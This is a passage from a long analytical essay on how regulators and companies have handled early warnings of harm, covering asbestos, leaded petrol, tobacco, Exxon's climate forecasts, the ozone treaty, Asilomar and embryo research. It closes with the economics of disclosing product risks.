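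Money mattered at least as much as science. Turner Brothers, the asbestos company in Rochdale, made almost £9 million in 1965, while the widows of workers with asbestosis received £1 a week under terms that had hardly changed since the 1930s. A company with that much at stake can afford to attend every hearing. Companies that sold leaded petrol and tobacco had similar sums to protect. The victims were scattered among many trades and towns, often did not know what had made them ill, and each had little to gain from a campaign. Many also needed their jobs, so they sided with their employers. The European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* quotes the preface to the Agency's first volume, which says that a lack of political will seems to have mattered even more than a lack of trusted information. This fits asbestos after 1930, when the government had its own study.

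Legislators often act only when a disaster is impossible to overlook, as the US Congress did after the *Moselle* exploded and again, a century later, after drug disasters. Asbestos killed far more people than steamboats did, but its victims died one at a time, in hospital, so their deaths were easier to overlook. Television eventually prompted the action that an explosion would have prompted sooner. Doll criticised the Jefferson film as unscientific and emotional, and he may have been right, but his own careful study had not had that effect in the 27 years since its publication.

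### False alarms and the red flag

Governments that respond to every warning will restrict some things that are harmless. For the first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, the European Environment Agency asked industry representatives for examples of this and received none that it thought suitable. For the second volume (2013), it commissioned a proper search. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from a few books by sceptics.

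Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a regulatory false positive if authorities had taken measures against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the risk did not exist. Only four cases met this definition. They classed 28 of the others as real dangers and 32 as still uncertain, and found that 11 had never led to regulation. In seven, the critics had looked at only part of the risk, and in six, reducing one danger increased another.

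They conclude that fear of false positives is misplaced, but their numbers don't support such a broad claim. The 32 uncertain cases may include many harmless products that regulators are restricting needlessly. Their definition makes it very hard to clear a suspected product, and they note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. Among the clear cases alone, there are four false alarms and 28 real dangers, which makes the false alarm rate one in eight instead of one in twenty-two. Their cases also come from published complaints rather than a sample of regulations, so the collection leaves out any inventor who gave up because of a rule and never wrote about it.

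The review is better evidence of how reliable the critics were. They set out to find overreactions, but nearly a third of their examples were real dangers, including acid rain, PCBs and the destruction of the ozone layer.

Two of the four false alarms led to restrictions on products. American regulators required a cancer warning on saccharin, a sweetener that caused bladder tumours in rats by a mechanism that does not seem to operate in people. They also held back approval of food irradiation for years. In the third, the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn to make up for expected losses from a blight, which did much less damage than the department expected.

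The fourth did the most harm. In early 1976 a new influenza strain, similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, but a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome, was more common among the 40 million people who had the vaccine. By mid-December officials had received reports of 107 cases and six deaths, and they stopped the programme.

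Britain's Red Flag Acts are the usual example of a law that stifled an invention, and *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* treats them as a case of regulation that did unintended harm. The Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Each vehicle needed a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878 but still required someone to walk ahead. It exempted light vehicles from these rules only in 1896, when it allowed them to travel at up to 14 miles an hour. There were car makers in France and Germany by then, but hardly any in Britain.

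The Acts made more sense when Parliament passed them. It meant them for steam traction engines weighing many tons, which broke up road surfaces and frightened horses, and Karl Benz did not patent his petrol car until 1886. Parliament's mistake was to leave the rule in force for ten years after lighter vehicles appeared, much as the US Congress did with the Delaney Clause on food additives. Fears about the motor car were justified. By 1930 road accidents were killing more than 7,000 people a year in Great Britain, but a man with a flag was a poor way to prevent them.

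### When it pays to wait

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) borrows an argument for delay from finance. A firm that can postpone an investment holds a "real option", the right but not the obligation to invest later, which is valuable because the firm may learn more in the meantime. A regulator who holds back a rule has a similar option. Rinehart was arguing against state bills on artificial intelligence, but he says officials can still act while they wait, using their existing powers over fraud, discrimination and defective products.

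A simple calculation shows when he is right. Let p be the probability that a product is dangerous, K the total loss from permanently banning a harmless one, d the eventual damage from each year's use of a dangerous one, and n the number of years of use before the evidence is clear. The expected costs are:

Ban now: (1 − p) × K

Wait for the evidence: p × n × d

Suppose a technology has a one in five chance of being harmful. Banning it would lose 100 units of benefit if it is safe, and allowing it would do 20 units of harm a year if it is not. The expected loss from banning it now is 80. If one year of use shows whether it is harmful, the expected loss from waiting is only 4, so waiting is better. If it takes 40 years, as with mesothelioma, the expected loss from waiting is 160. The two losses are equal if it takes 20 years.

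Waiting therefore makes sense when evidence arrives quickly and the damage in the meantime is small or reversible. It fails when the harm is slow to appear, because damage accumulates while nobody learns anything, or when the harm is very large and permanent. With the same odds, waiting even one year to act is a mistake if the product could do more than 400 of damage in its first year.

The calculation also depends on somebody collecting the evidence. Britain waited more than 30 years after Deane's report and learned little for most of that time, because nobody surveyed the workers until the end, even though Deane had asked for the right statistics at the start.

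Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that statutes are "sticky" because businesses adapt to them and then defend them, so a hasty mistake can last for decades. They cite a Californian flammability rule for furniture that in effect became a national standard and spread flame retardants that may be toxic. They would prefer to leave most problems to the courts. If legislators must act, they want expiry dates and reviews, as Marchant does, and laws that take effect only once an agency can enforce them. These provisions weaken the case for waiting, since a rule that lapses when the evidence clears a product does much less harm than a permanent ban.

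Relying on the courts worked badly for asbestos. In 1965, a study of London hospital records linked mesothelioma to living near an asbestos factory, but people who had grown up near a Turner Brothers factory did not win a case until 30 years later. A court case needs an injured person and an identifiable culprit, and both are hard to identify when a disease develops slowly.

There are often options between banning something and doing nothing. In 1976 one member of the influenza advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The director of the Center for Disease Control thought people would die while doctors were distributing the stored vaccine. He had reason to worry, because in 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before massive outbreaks began. In hindsight, a stockpile would have kept most of the protection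 and avoided the injuries from vaccination.

### The ozone treaty

Molina and Rowland published their hypothesis in June 1974, when CFCs were already in wide use. Ozone shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that they drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. The chlorine then reacts as follows:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

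A chlorine atom from a CFC is free again after it destroys ozone, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured any loss of ozone, and a few other countries did much the same. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve CFC consumption by the end of the century, before scientists had firmly established what caused the hole.

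Acting on CFCs was easier than acting on asbestos for several reasons. A small number of companies made nearly all the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, endorsed international limits in 1986 and had the laboratories to develop substitutes. American firms had already lost the spray-can market and wanted their foreign competitors to face the same restrictions. Voters in rich countries also understood the danger of skin cancer. The negotiators limited trade with countries that stayed out of the treaty, and required regular scientific reviews so that governments could tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. Governments did so in 1990 and 1992, and ended almost all CFC production in developed countries by 1996.

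Waiting would have caused lasting harm, because some CFCs stay in the atmosphere for a century. A presentation for CHE (2013), a health and environment network, credits action since 1987 with preventing 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts, figures it takes from the UN Environment Programme. These estimates come from models of a world without the treaty, so they are less certain than a count of patients.

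Critics rightly complained that the first version of the Montreal Protocol was too weak, because chlorine in the atmosphere would have kept rising even after CFCs were cut by half. India and China stayed out until rich countries set up a fund in 1990 to help pay for replacing the chemicals. The treaty also did not account for the substitutes' effect on the climate. Many manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments did not agree to cut those until 2016.

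### Asilomar and the gene-splicing guidelines

Molecular biologists acted earlier still. Scientists first spliced DNA from different organisms in 1972 and 1973, and in July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, which they worried might give bacteria new toxins, resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar and agreed that most of the work could resume if precautions matched the estimated danger. Laboratories could contain an organism physically, with sealed cabinets and filtered air, or biologically, by using strains too weak to survive outside.

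In June 1976, only three years after the main technical advance, the US National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research, turned this into guidelines. It set four levels of physical containment, prohibited the experiments that seemed most dangerous and had universities form committees to check compliance. A laboratory that broke the rules could lose its grants.

The scientists could move so quickly because there were few of them, most depended on the same funder and almost none yet had a product to sell. A pause of some months did them little harm. The funder could also change the guidelines without Congress amending a statute, and it began to relax them substantially in 1979 as further tests found less danger than people had feared.

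Some participants, notably James Watson, later said the exercise had been unnecessary. No one has traced an outbreak of disease to this research, which suggests that the early fears were exaggerated, though the precautions may have helped. Even if the alarm was false, the precautions imposed little burden.

Other critics, including Senator Edward Kennedy, complained that scientists had been making public policy in private. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its own hearings and temporarily halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. The Asilomar scientists had also left ethics, biological weapons and deliberate release off the agenda, and their rules bound only institutions with federal money. Companies followed the rules voluntarily, so nothing required them to keep doing so when commercial pressure later grew.

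### From the Warnock report to a regulator

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, was born in England in July 1978. Four years later the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider what the law should allow. In its 1984 report, the committee recommended a licensing authority for fertility clinics and embryo research, and a criminal ban on keeping a human embryo alive in the laboratory beyond 14 days. The primitive streak, the first sign of the body's axis, appears at about that point, and after that an embryo can no longer split into twins.

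In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have stopped embryo research, but its opponents used up the available time and it lapsed. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists then set up a voluntary licensing body, which gave scientists a record of good behaviour to point to. Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990, and the authority it created began work in 1991, 13 years after the birth of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, and seven years after the Warnock report.

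The 14-day limit helped because an inspector could check it by counting days, without settling when human life begins. The Act also required a lay chair and a lay majority on the authority, so the people who did the research could not outvote everyone else. Researchers supported licensing because they had just seen that the alternative might be a ban. The limit also hardly restricted their work, because until 2016 nobody had kept an embryo alive in the laboratory for anywhere near 14 days.

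Three of the committee's 16 members opposed all research on embryos, and critics who share their view say that licensing only regulates something that is wrong. Others have argued that the report chose the 14-day limit for convenience and gave little moral reasoning for it. That criticism became harder to ignore once scientists could reach the limit and some asked to extend it. The law also paid little attention to fertility treatment as a business. The authority can license and inspect clinics, but it has no power over private clinics' prices and little over the unproven extra treatments they sell.

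## What have companies done with evidence against their own products?

Historians need a company's internal papers to compare what it knew about its product with what it told the public, and they now have such papers for leaded petrol, cigarettes and fossil fuels. The makers of leaded petrol controlled most of the research on its safety. Cigarette companies paid for research that kept open the question of whether smoking caused cancer. Exxon's scientists published many of their findings on global warming, while its executives told the public that nobody could make reliable predictions.

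### How leaded petrol reached the market

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped petrol engines from knocking, which allowed the company to build more powerful ones. Treating a gallon cost a penny. Lead was a well-known poison, and *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) describes how the US Public Health Service was warned in October 1922 that lead dust would probably linger over busy streets. One senior official wanted experiments, but the head of the division that would have done them objected that they might take a year and suggested relying on the industry for data. When the Surgeon General asked the chemical company DuPont about the risk, Thomas Midgley of General Motors replied that he and his colleagues had thought about it seriously but had no experimental data. The leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

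General Motors expected people to distrust a study of its own, so it paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust from leaded gasoline on animals. At first the Bureau was fairly free to publish its conclusions. By June 1924 it had to submit manuscripts to the company for "comment and criticism". Two months later the Ethyl Corporation, newly formed to sell the lead additive, had the word "approval" added, which gave it a veto. Bureau staff left the word "lead" out of their letters in case one leaked. Despite this secrecy, General Motors' research director told the American Medical Association in July 1924 that the study would find no danger of lead poisoning from exhaust.

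That October, five of the 49 men who processed tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey died, and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. Midgley blamed careless workers when he spoke to reporters, and washed his hands in the liquid to show that it was harmless. He had taken a long holiday the year before to recover from lead poisoning. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) quotes a confidential DuPont history, according to which DuPont engineers had visited Bayway a month before the deaths and found the precautions "grossly inadequate". The Bureau of Mines released its reassuring results the day after the fifth man died. New York City, Philadelphia and several other places banned the petrol anyway.

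The Surgeon General called a conference for 20 May 1925. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a speech from that April in which Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Collingridge's book described this dilemma 55 years later. Henderson wanted the makers to prove the additive harmless before they sold it. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments.

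The companies also told the public that there was no alternative to tetraethyl lead. In April 1925 Midgley said it was the only material available, but three years earlier he had called alcohol "the fuel of the future" in an internal memo. In September 1925 Howard privately told General Motors' head of research that petrol blended with benzene prevented knock at least as well as leaded petrol. Kovarik concludes from such memos that the companies' claim was untrue. It is unclear from the memos whether refiners could have supplied the alternatives as cheaply, since a useful blend needed 10 to 20 per cent alcohol and lead cost only a penny a gallon, but the memos show that the companies withheld from the conference the information it needed to ask that question.

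Ethyl suspended production and sales when the conference ended, and a committee of medical experts began a study. Its investigators examined 252 drivers, garage hands and factory workers, none of whom had used leaded petrol for much more than two years. After seven months the committee found "no good grounds" for a ban. One member estimated the lead in street air using an Ethyl laboratory test, in which 70 per cent of the lead appeared to stay in the engine. An engine cannot keep storing lead for long, so the estimate was much too low. The committee warned that longer use might cause chronic disease and urged Congress to fund further studies. The government did not fund them, and Ethyl paid for the research instead.

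### Kehoe's threshold and Patterson's clean laboratory

Robert Kehoe, a professor of physiology at the University of Cincinnati and Ethyl's medical director, ran that research for the next four decades. He argued that people had always had lead in their bodies, that the body disposed of it, and that it did no harm below a certain level. To find that level, he had people eat or breathe measured amounts of lead for months or years, and looked for symptoms a doctor could detect. His thresholds were 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children.

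Kehoe's argument had two weaknesses. Everyone he could test had grown up with lead in pipes, paint and food, so finding it in everybody did not show that it was natural. And a medical examination would miss slow damage to a child's brain. In the mid-1970s the average American child under six had 16.5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, a level within official limits until 1990. Kehoe's position was difficult to challenge because hardly anyone else did the research. Critics had to prove that lower levels caused harm, but Ethyl and the lead industry funded most of the laboratories that could have tested this.

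Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to study lead pollution by accident. He was estimating the age of the Earth from the rate at which uranium decays into lead, and lead from the air, his clothes and even his hair kept contaminating his samples. After developing a way to keep it out, he realised that earlier researchers had mistaken modern contamination for the natural background. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. That figure has held up reasonably well. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, a recent review, puts the peak at between 100 and 2,600 times the natural level.

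Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper before publication. He thought Patterson "woefully ignorant", but advised the journal to print the paper so that others could demolish it. Both men testified to a Senate committee in 1966. Kovarik writes that Patterson lost his research funding because of his stand, and that oil industry members of a university board pressed his dean to dismiss him. Later measurements of polar ice and deep-sea sediment confirmed Patterson's results.

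Patterson had shown that the usual amount of lead was not natural, but not whether it was harmful. The psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and his colleagues studied this in the 1970s by collecting teeth from 2,500 schoolchildren, because teeth record past exposure better than blood does. After adjusting for social class and other differences, they found that children with more lead did worse on every measure of school performance. A scientist working with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data. In 1991 a law firm that represented Ethyl prompted a second investigation, but both inquiries cleared him.

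Health research was only part of the reason the United States gave up leaded petrol. Car makers adopted catalytic converters to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970, and lead ruins these converters. General Motors, one of the lead additive's inventors, had sold its share of the manufacturer, Ethyl, in 1962, so it now had a commercial reason to get rid of the additive. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* records that the official who drafted the first health-based limit in 1972 had trouble finding scientists who would support it publicly. Ethyl sued, but in 1976 an appeals court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could act without proof of actual harm. The Supreme Court set a higher standard for benzene four years later.

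Between 1970 and 1986, the lead content of American petrol fell by more than 98 per cent. By 1996 the average blood lead level had dropped to 3.6 micrograms per decilitre. Other sources of lead, such as paint and food cans, were also declining, but many other countries recorded similar falls in blood lead when they phased out leaded petrol. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

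### The cigarette makers' research council

In 1950 two large studies compared the smoking habits of lung cancer patients with those of other patients. In the American study, 96.5 per cent of the men with the most common types of lung cancer were at least moderately heavy smokers, against 73.7 per cent of the men without cancer. In the British study, by Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, two of 649 men with lung cancer had never smoked, compared with 27 of 649 men without it. These figures showed an association, and it was reasonable to ask whether something other than smoking explained it. In 1953 researchers produced tumours in mice by painting cigarette tar on the animals' skin.

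In December 1953, the heads of the main American tobacco companies met in New York and hired John W. Hill, the head of a large public relations firm. Hill persuaded them that supporting science would be better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. On 4 January 1954, the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They told readers that experts disagreed about what caused lung cancer, that there were many possible causes, and that there was no proof cigarettes were one of them. They called their customers' health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration" and announced a research committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research.

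Tobacco companies said different things in private than in public. In 1953 a chemist at R.J. Reynolds reviewed the published research for the company and concluded that it tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1963 the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

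*The science of spin* defines "manufactured doubt" as deliberately misrepresenting knowable facts to promote an agenda. The council used a subtler method than inventing results. It gave many of its grants to respectable scientists for sound work on heredity, viruses and cell biology, which was useful but could not show whether cigarettes caused cancer. Funding this work let the companies say that they were paying for research and that the research was unfinished. It also gave them credible scientists who could truthfully say that cancer was complicated.

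Tobacco companies also demanded more proof. When doctors found that smokers got more lung cancer, the companies replied that a statistical association proves nothing. When mice developed tumours, they replied that mice are not people. They also pointed out that most smokers never get lung cancer and that nobody knew the exact mechanism. A careful scientist might fairly raise any of these objections, but could also say what result would change his mind. The companies kept making new demands for decades as the evidence accumulated.

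Parts of this model predate the tobacco industry's use of it, although a former insurance executive quoted in *Social Studies of Science and denialism* credits that industry with creating it. Ethyl was paying for Kehoe's work in the 1920s, and American sugar producers set up a research foundation in 1943. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* reports that the tobacco committee hired the sugar foundation's first scientific director in 1954. He could have passed on what he had learned there, but his appointment alone doesn't prove that he did.

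In 1999 the US government sued the main cigarette companies under an anti-racketeering law. Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in 2006 that they had deceived the public for half a century about the diseases smoking causes, the addictiveness of nicotine, "light" cigarettes, second-hand smoke and their marketing to young people. She found that they had used the research council to help them pretend that the link between smoking and disease was still an open question, and that they had suppressed or destroyed damaging research. An appeals court upheld most of her ruling in 2009. She ordered the companies to publish corrections, but an earlier appeal decision prevented her from making them hand over their past profits. Appeals over the wording delayed the first corrections until 2017.

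### How good were Exxon's forecasts?

From the late 1970s, Exxon employed scientists who studied global warming. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, collected every temperature projection they could find in the company's available internal papers and its scientists' journal articles. They found 16, dating from 1977 to 2003, in seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed publications. Exxon's own scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of them, mostly with university colleagues, and the other four came from outside research.

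They compared each of the 16 projections with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019. A projection passed if the difference between projected and observed warming was within the margin of error. Ten passed, or 12 after they allowed for differences between actual emissions and what the forecasters had assumed. Their headline range of 63 to 83 per cent also depends on what they counted. Ten out of 16 is 63 per cent, but several projections were high, central and low versions on the same graph. Counting each graph or table once gives ten out of 12, or 83 per cent.

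A vague forecast with wide margins passes such a test easily, so they also calculated a skill score:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error of assuming no warming)

If the world warmed by 0.20°C per decade and a model had projected 0.25°C, the model's error would be 0.05°C per decade. Assuming no warming would have given an error of 0.20°C per decade, so the model's skill would be 75 per cent. A perfect forecast scores 100 per cent, and a score below zero means that assuming no change would have been more accurate.

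| Projections | Average skill |
|---|---|
| All 16 reported by Exxon scientists | 67% |
| The 12 from Exxon's own models | 72% |
| 18 academic and government projections, 1970 to 2007 | 69% |
| James Hansen of NASA, three scenarios given to Congress in 1988 | 38 to 66% |

The 1977 projection, which came from outside the company, was too high and scored below zero. The best projection, from a 1985 publication, scored 99 per cent. Exxon's planners produced one projection themselves and sent it to managers in 1982, marked as proprietary. It scored 82 per cent but narrowly failed the other test. On average, the scientists projected warming of 0.20°C per decade, almost the same as the 0.19°C in the independent studies.

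In 1999 Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections relied on "completely unproven" models or "sheer speculation". In 2015 his successor, Rex Tillerson, said the models were not good enough to show how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, but the company's 1982 projection implied a difference of 1.3°C. Its scientists had typically estimated that the human effect on temperature would become detectable in 2000, give or take five years. In 1995 the UN's climate panel announced that it had detected a human effect, but in 2004 the company was still saying that uncertainty prevented an objective judgement about the human role.

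Exxon's spokesman, Todd Spitler, replied that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong. In a statement printed by Common Dreams, he accused critics of "recasting well-intended, internal policy debates" as a disinformation campaign, and said the company's understanding had developed along with other scientists'. In an Associated Press report carried by the Peninsula Clarion, he said Exxon's research had produced more than 150 papers, 50 of them peer-reviewed. In 2019 the company won a case in New York over whether it had misled investors about climate costs.

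The reply is strongest on secrecy, since Exxon published its most accurate forecast and governments could get the same information from university scientists. The reply doesn't explain the executives' statements. An internal debate would explain why some memos disagreed with others, but Supran and colleagues found no point at which company scientists suggested that human-caused warming would not happen. They also cite a 1988 internal memo that proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. Two of the three authors have advised plaintiffs suing oil companies and supported campaigns against them, so readers have reason to check their choice of quotations. This is less of a concern for the skill scores, which anyone with the documents and the temperature records can recalculate.

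### How the evidence came out

Each period in the table starts with an early warning or private finding and ends with the event that made that evidence hard to deny or showed outsiders what the company had known.

| Subject | Early warning or private finding | What exposed it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, the contamination | 1922, warning about street dust | 1965, Patterson's measurements | 43 years |
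| Leaded petrol, the makers' conduct | 1922, letters to officials | 1985, historians' work in government archives | 63 years |
| Cigarettes | 1953, chemist's review at R.J. Reynolds | 1994, leak of Brown & Williamson papers | 41 years |
| Exxon | 1977, briefing to managers | 2015, journalists' investigation | 38 years |

Of these methods, only independent measurement could reveal the harm without the company's papers. For this, Patterson needed clean equipment, a secure job and an interest in lead unrelated to petrol. But measurement cannot show what a company knew, which matters when a court is deciding whether the company deceived its customers.

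Lawsuits can bring such evidence out because a court can order a company to hand over its files. In 1994 someone anonymously sent several thousand pages of Brown & Williamson's papers to Stanton Glantz, a professor in San Francisco. In the same year Minnesota and other states began suing the industry for the cost of treating smokers, and settlements in 1998 made millions of pages public. Individual smokers had been suing since the 1950s with almost no success, partly because the companies could outspend them, so it took state governments to get the files. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence* uses these papers to trace how cigarette makers used lawyers and consultants to put their case to a medical committee that the Food and Drug Administration had commissioned.

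When evidence is disclosed late, most of the people it could have helped do not benefit. Kovarik reports that when environmental lawyers went to court over leaded petrol in 1974, none of them knew that public health experts had fought against it in the 1920s. Exxon's papers may still affect pending cases. Patrick Parenteau, a law professor quoted by Fortune (2023), called the study of the company's projections "a stick of dynamite" for the many American cities and states suing oil companies.

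### Are these only the worst firms?

Lawyers sue companies that seem to have done serious harm and can afford to pay, and they publicise the most damaging memos they find. A company that discovers a danger and quietly changes its product may never be sued, so its files stay closed. The cases of leaded petrol, cigarettes and oil therefore cannot show how often companies hide evidence. This selection bias is less of a problem within each industry. Ethyl controlled the American market for its petrol additive, and the tobacco judgment covered nearly all the large cigarette makers, so these cases did not single out a few bad firms among many honest competitors.

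Some companies have acted quickly. In September 1980 the US Centers for Disease Control reported that 71 per cent of a group of women with toxic shock syndrome, a sudden and sometimes fatal illness, had used Rely tampons, compared with 26 per cent of healthy women. Procter & Gamble, which made Rely, withdrew it within days. The company was under pressure from the Food and Drug Administration and had many other products to sell, whereas cigarette companies depended on one. The illness also struck within days of use, so the company could not expect the evidence to stay unclear for long.

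In January 1974 the chemical company B.F. Goodrich told the government that several workers at its Kentucky plant had died of a very rare liver cancer. The workers had handled vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC plastic. Federal officials issued an emergency limit within three months. Goodrich reported the deaths promptly after its plant doctor recognised the pattern. But vinyl chloride producers had known for at least a year that the gas caused the same cancer in rats, and had agreed to keep those results confidential.

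Ethyl's suspension of sales in 1925 was also voluntary, and Rosner and Markowitz count it as a significant victory for the critics at the time. It came seven months after the deaths at Bayway and lasted just over nine months. By then several cities and states had banned the petrol. Sales resumed once the committee had reported, and no law required anyone to continue the research.

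## When does a company disclose a risk it could hide?

A company can gain by hiding a risk when buyers can't tell whether it is concealing a bad result or never ran the test. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a proof that a seller who knows how good his product is, and cannot lie about it, does best to tell buyers everything, because they will assume the worst if he says nothing. By that reasoning, the vinyl chloride producers who agreed to keep their evidence of cancer in rats confidential should have gained nothing by it. The proof is valid, but it assumes that buyers know the seller has the information, and often they don't.

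### Why silence should give a seller away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a merchant selling closed boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. The merchant may say nothing, or say that a box holds "at least" some number, but he may not lie. If he says nothing, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a merchant with three apples would have said "at least three" and charged more. If he says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a merchant with seven would have said "at least seven".

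The same reasoning applies to safety. Suppose buyers would pay $100 for the safest version of a product and $75, $50, $25 or nothing for the more dangerous ones, and think all five equally likely. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would pay the average, $50. The sellers of the $100 and $75 versions would therefore gain by publishing their test results. Buyers would then know that a silent seller had one of the other three versions, worth $25 on average, so the seller of the $50 version would publish too. The remaining two versions would be worth $12.50 on average, so the seller of the $25 version would also publish. Only the seller of the worthless version would have no reason to publish, and buyers would infer from his silence that his product was the most dangerous. Economists call this unravelling.

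*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who chooses which facts to show a customer. The customer's best attitude is "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Neither proof relies on competition or reputation, and Grossman's seller is a monopolist who will never see his customers again.

The argument needs six assumptions:

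1. The seller knows how safe the product is.
2. Buyers know that he knows.
3. He cannot lie, because buyers can check his claim later or the law punishes false ones.
4. Disclosure costs him nothing.
5. Buyers know what to ask, understand the answer and draw the right conclusion from silence.
6. Buyers agree on which results are better.

These assumptions failed for leaded petrol, whose makers sold it without first testing its exhaust, and for cigarettes, whose makers deceived the public.

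Grossman also considered cases where no one can check what a seller says about a product's quality. A carmaker can still promise to pay if the car breaks down, and buyers will be suspicious if it offers less than a full warranty. He was surprised that sellers did not use warranties more often, noting that he could buy theft insurance, but not from the companies that sold burglar alarms. Warranties would have done little about asbestos, since few customers would rely on a promise to pay for an illness 40 years later.

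Grossman argued that the government would not need to require disclosure if it were free. A broad legal duty to disclose could even do harm, because sellers afraid of lawsuits would bury the important facts under irrelevant ones. But he advised readers to treat this conclusion "with extreme caution", because his proof fails when disclosure is costly.

Milgrom showed that when buyers can take in only a few facts, a seller presents the most favorable ones. If he has ten test results and the customer can absorb three, he shows her the best three. A sensible customer assumes that the other seven are no better than the worst of those three, but she cannot tell whether they are slightly worse or disastrous. A company reporting on its own product, such as a drug or an AI model, can do the same if it may choose which tests to describe.

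### When the seller may not have tested

Managers often withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change their company's share price without helping its competitors. One explanation, from *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985), is that investors cannot be sure the manager has any information to withhold.

The same doubt protects a company that has found a danger. Let safety range from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and let buyers pay a price equal to the safety they expect. Let p be the chance that a firm has tested its product. Firms with a result above some threshold x publish it, and those with a result below x keep quiet. The silent firms are then a mixture of two groups:

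Untested firms: a share of 1 − p, with average safety 1/2

Tested firms with a result below x: a share of p·x, with average safety x/2

Their combined average is [(1 − p)/2 + p·x²/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p·x]. A firm whose result is exactly x gets the same price whether it publishes or not, so this average must equal x. Multiplying out gives:

p·x²/2 + (1 − p)·x − (1 − p)/2 = 0

If p is 0.5, this simplifies to x² + 2x − 1 = 0, and x is about 0.41. If p is 0.9, it becomes 9x² + 2x − 1 = 0, and x is about 0.24.

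| Chance that a firm has tested | Threshold x | Share of all firms that are silent | Share of silent firms hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When half the firms have tested, they hide the worst 41 per cent of their results. A firm that knows its product is as dangerous as possible can still sell it for 0.41, because buyers may think the firm never tested it. Firms that have not tested get the same price, although their products are worth 0.5 on average, because other firms' concealment lowers what buyers will pay. As more firms test, buyers grow more suspicious of silence and the share of results that firms hide falls, but slowly. Even if 99 firms in 100 have tested, about one tested firm in eleven still hides its result.

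Buyers in this example pay the right price on average for a product from a silent firm. But they cannot tell which silent firms have the dangerous products, so some will buy one and be hurt.

### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

A law that requires firms to publish whatever they find may leave buyers knowing less, as the economists Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite pointed out in 1985. They considered a seller who can test in secret and at no cost. Without the law, nobody believes him if he claims not to know, so he tests, and he discloses the result because buyers would assume the worst if he stayed silent. With the law, buyers can take his silence to mean that he never tested, so he may prefer not to test. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued in 1994 that when information costs money to acquire, people have more reason to acquire it if they may keep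 it to themselves.

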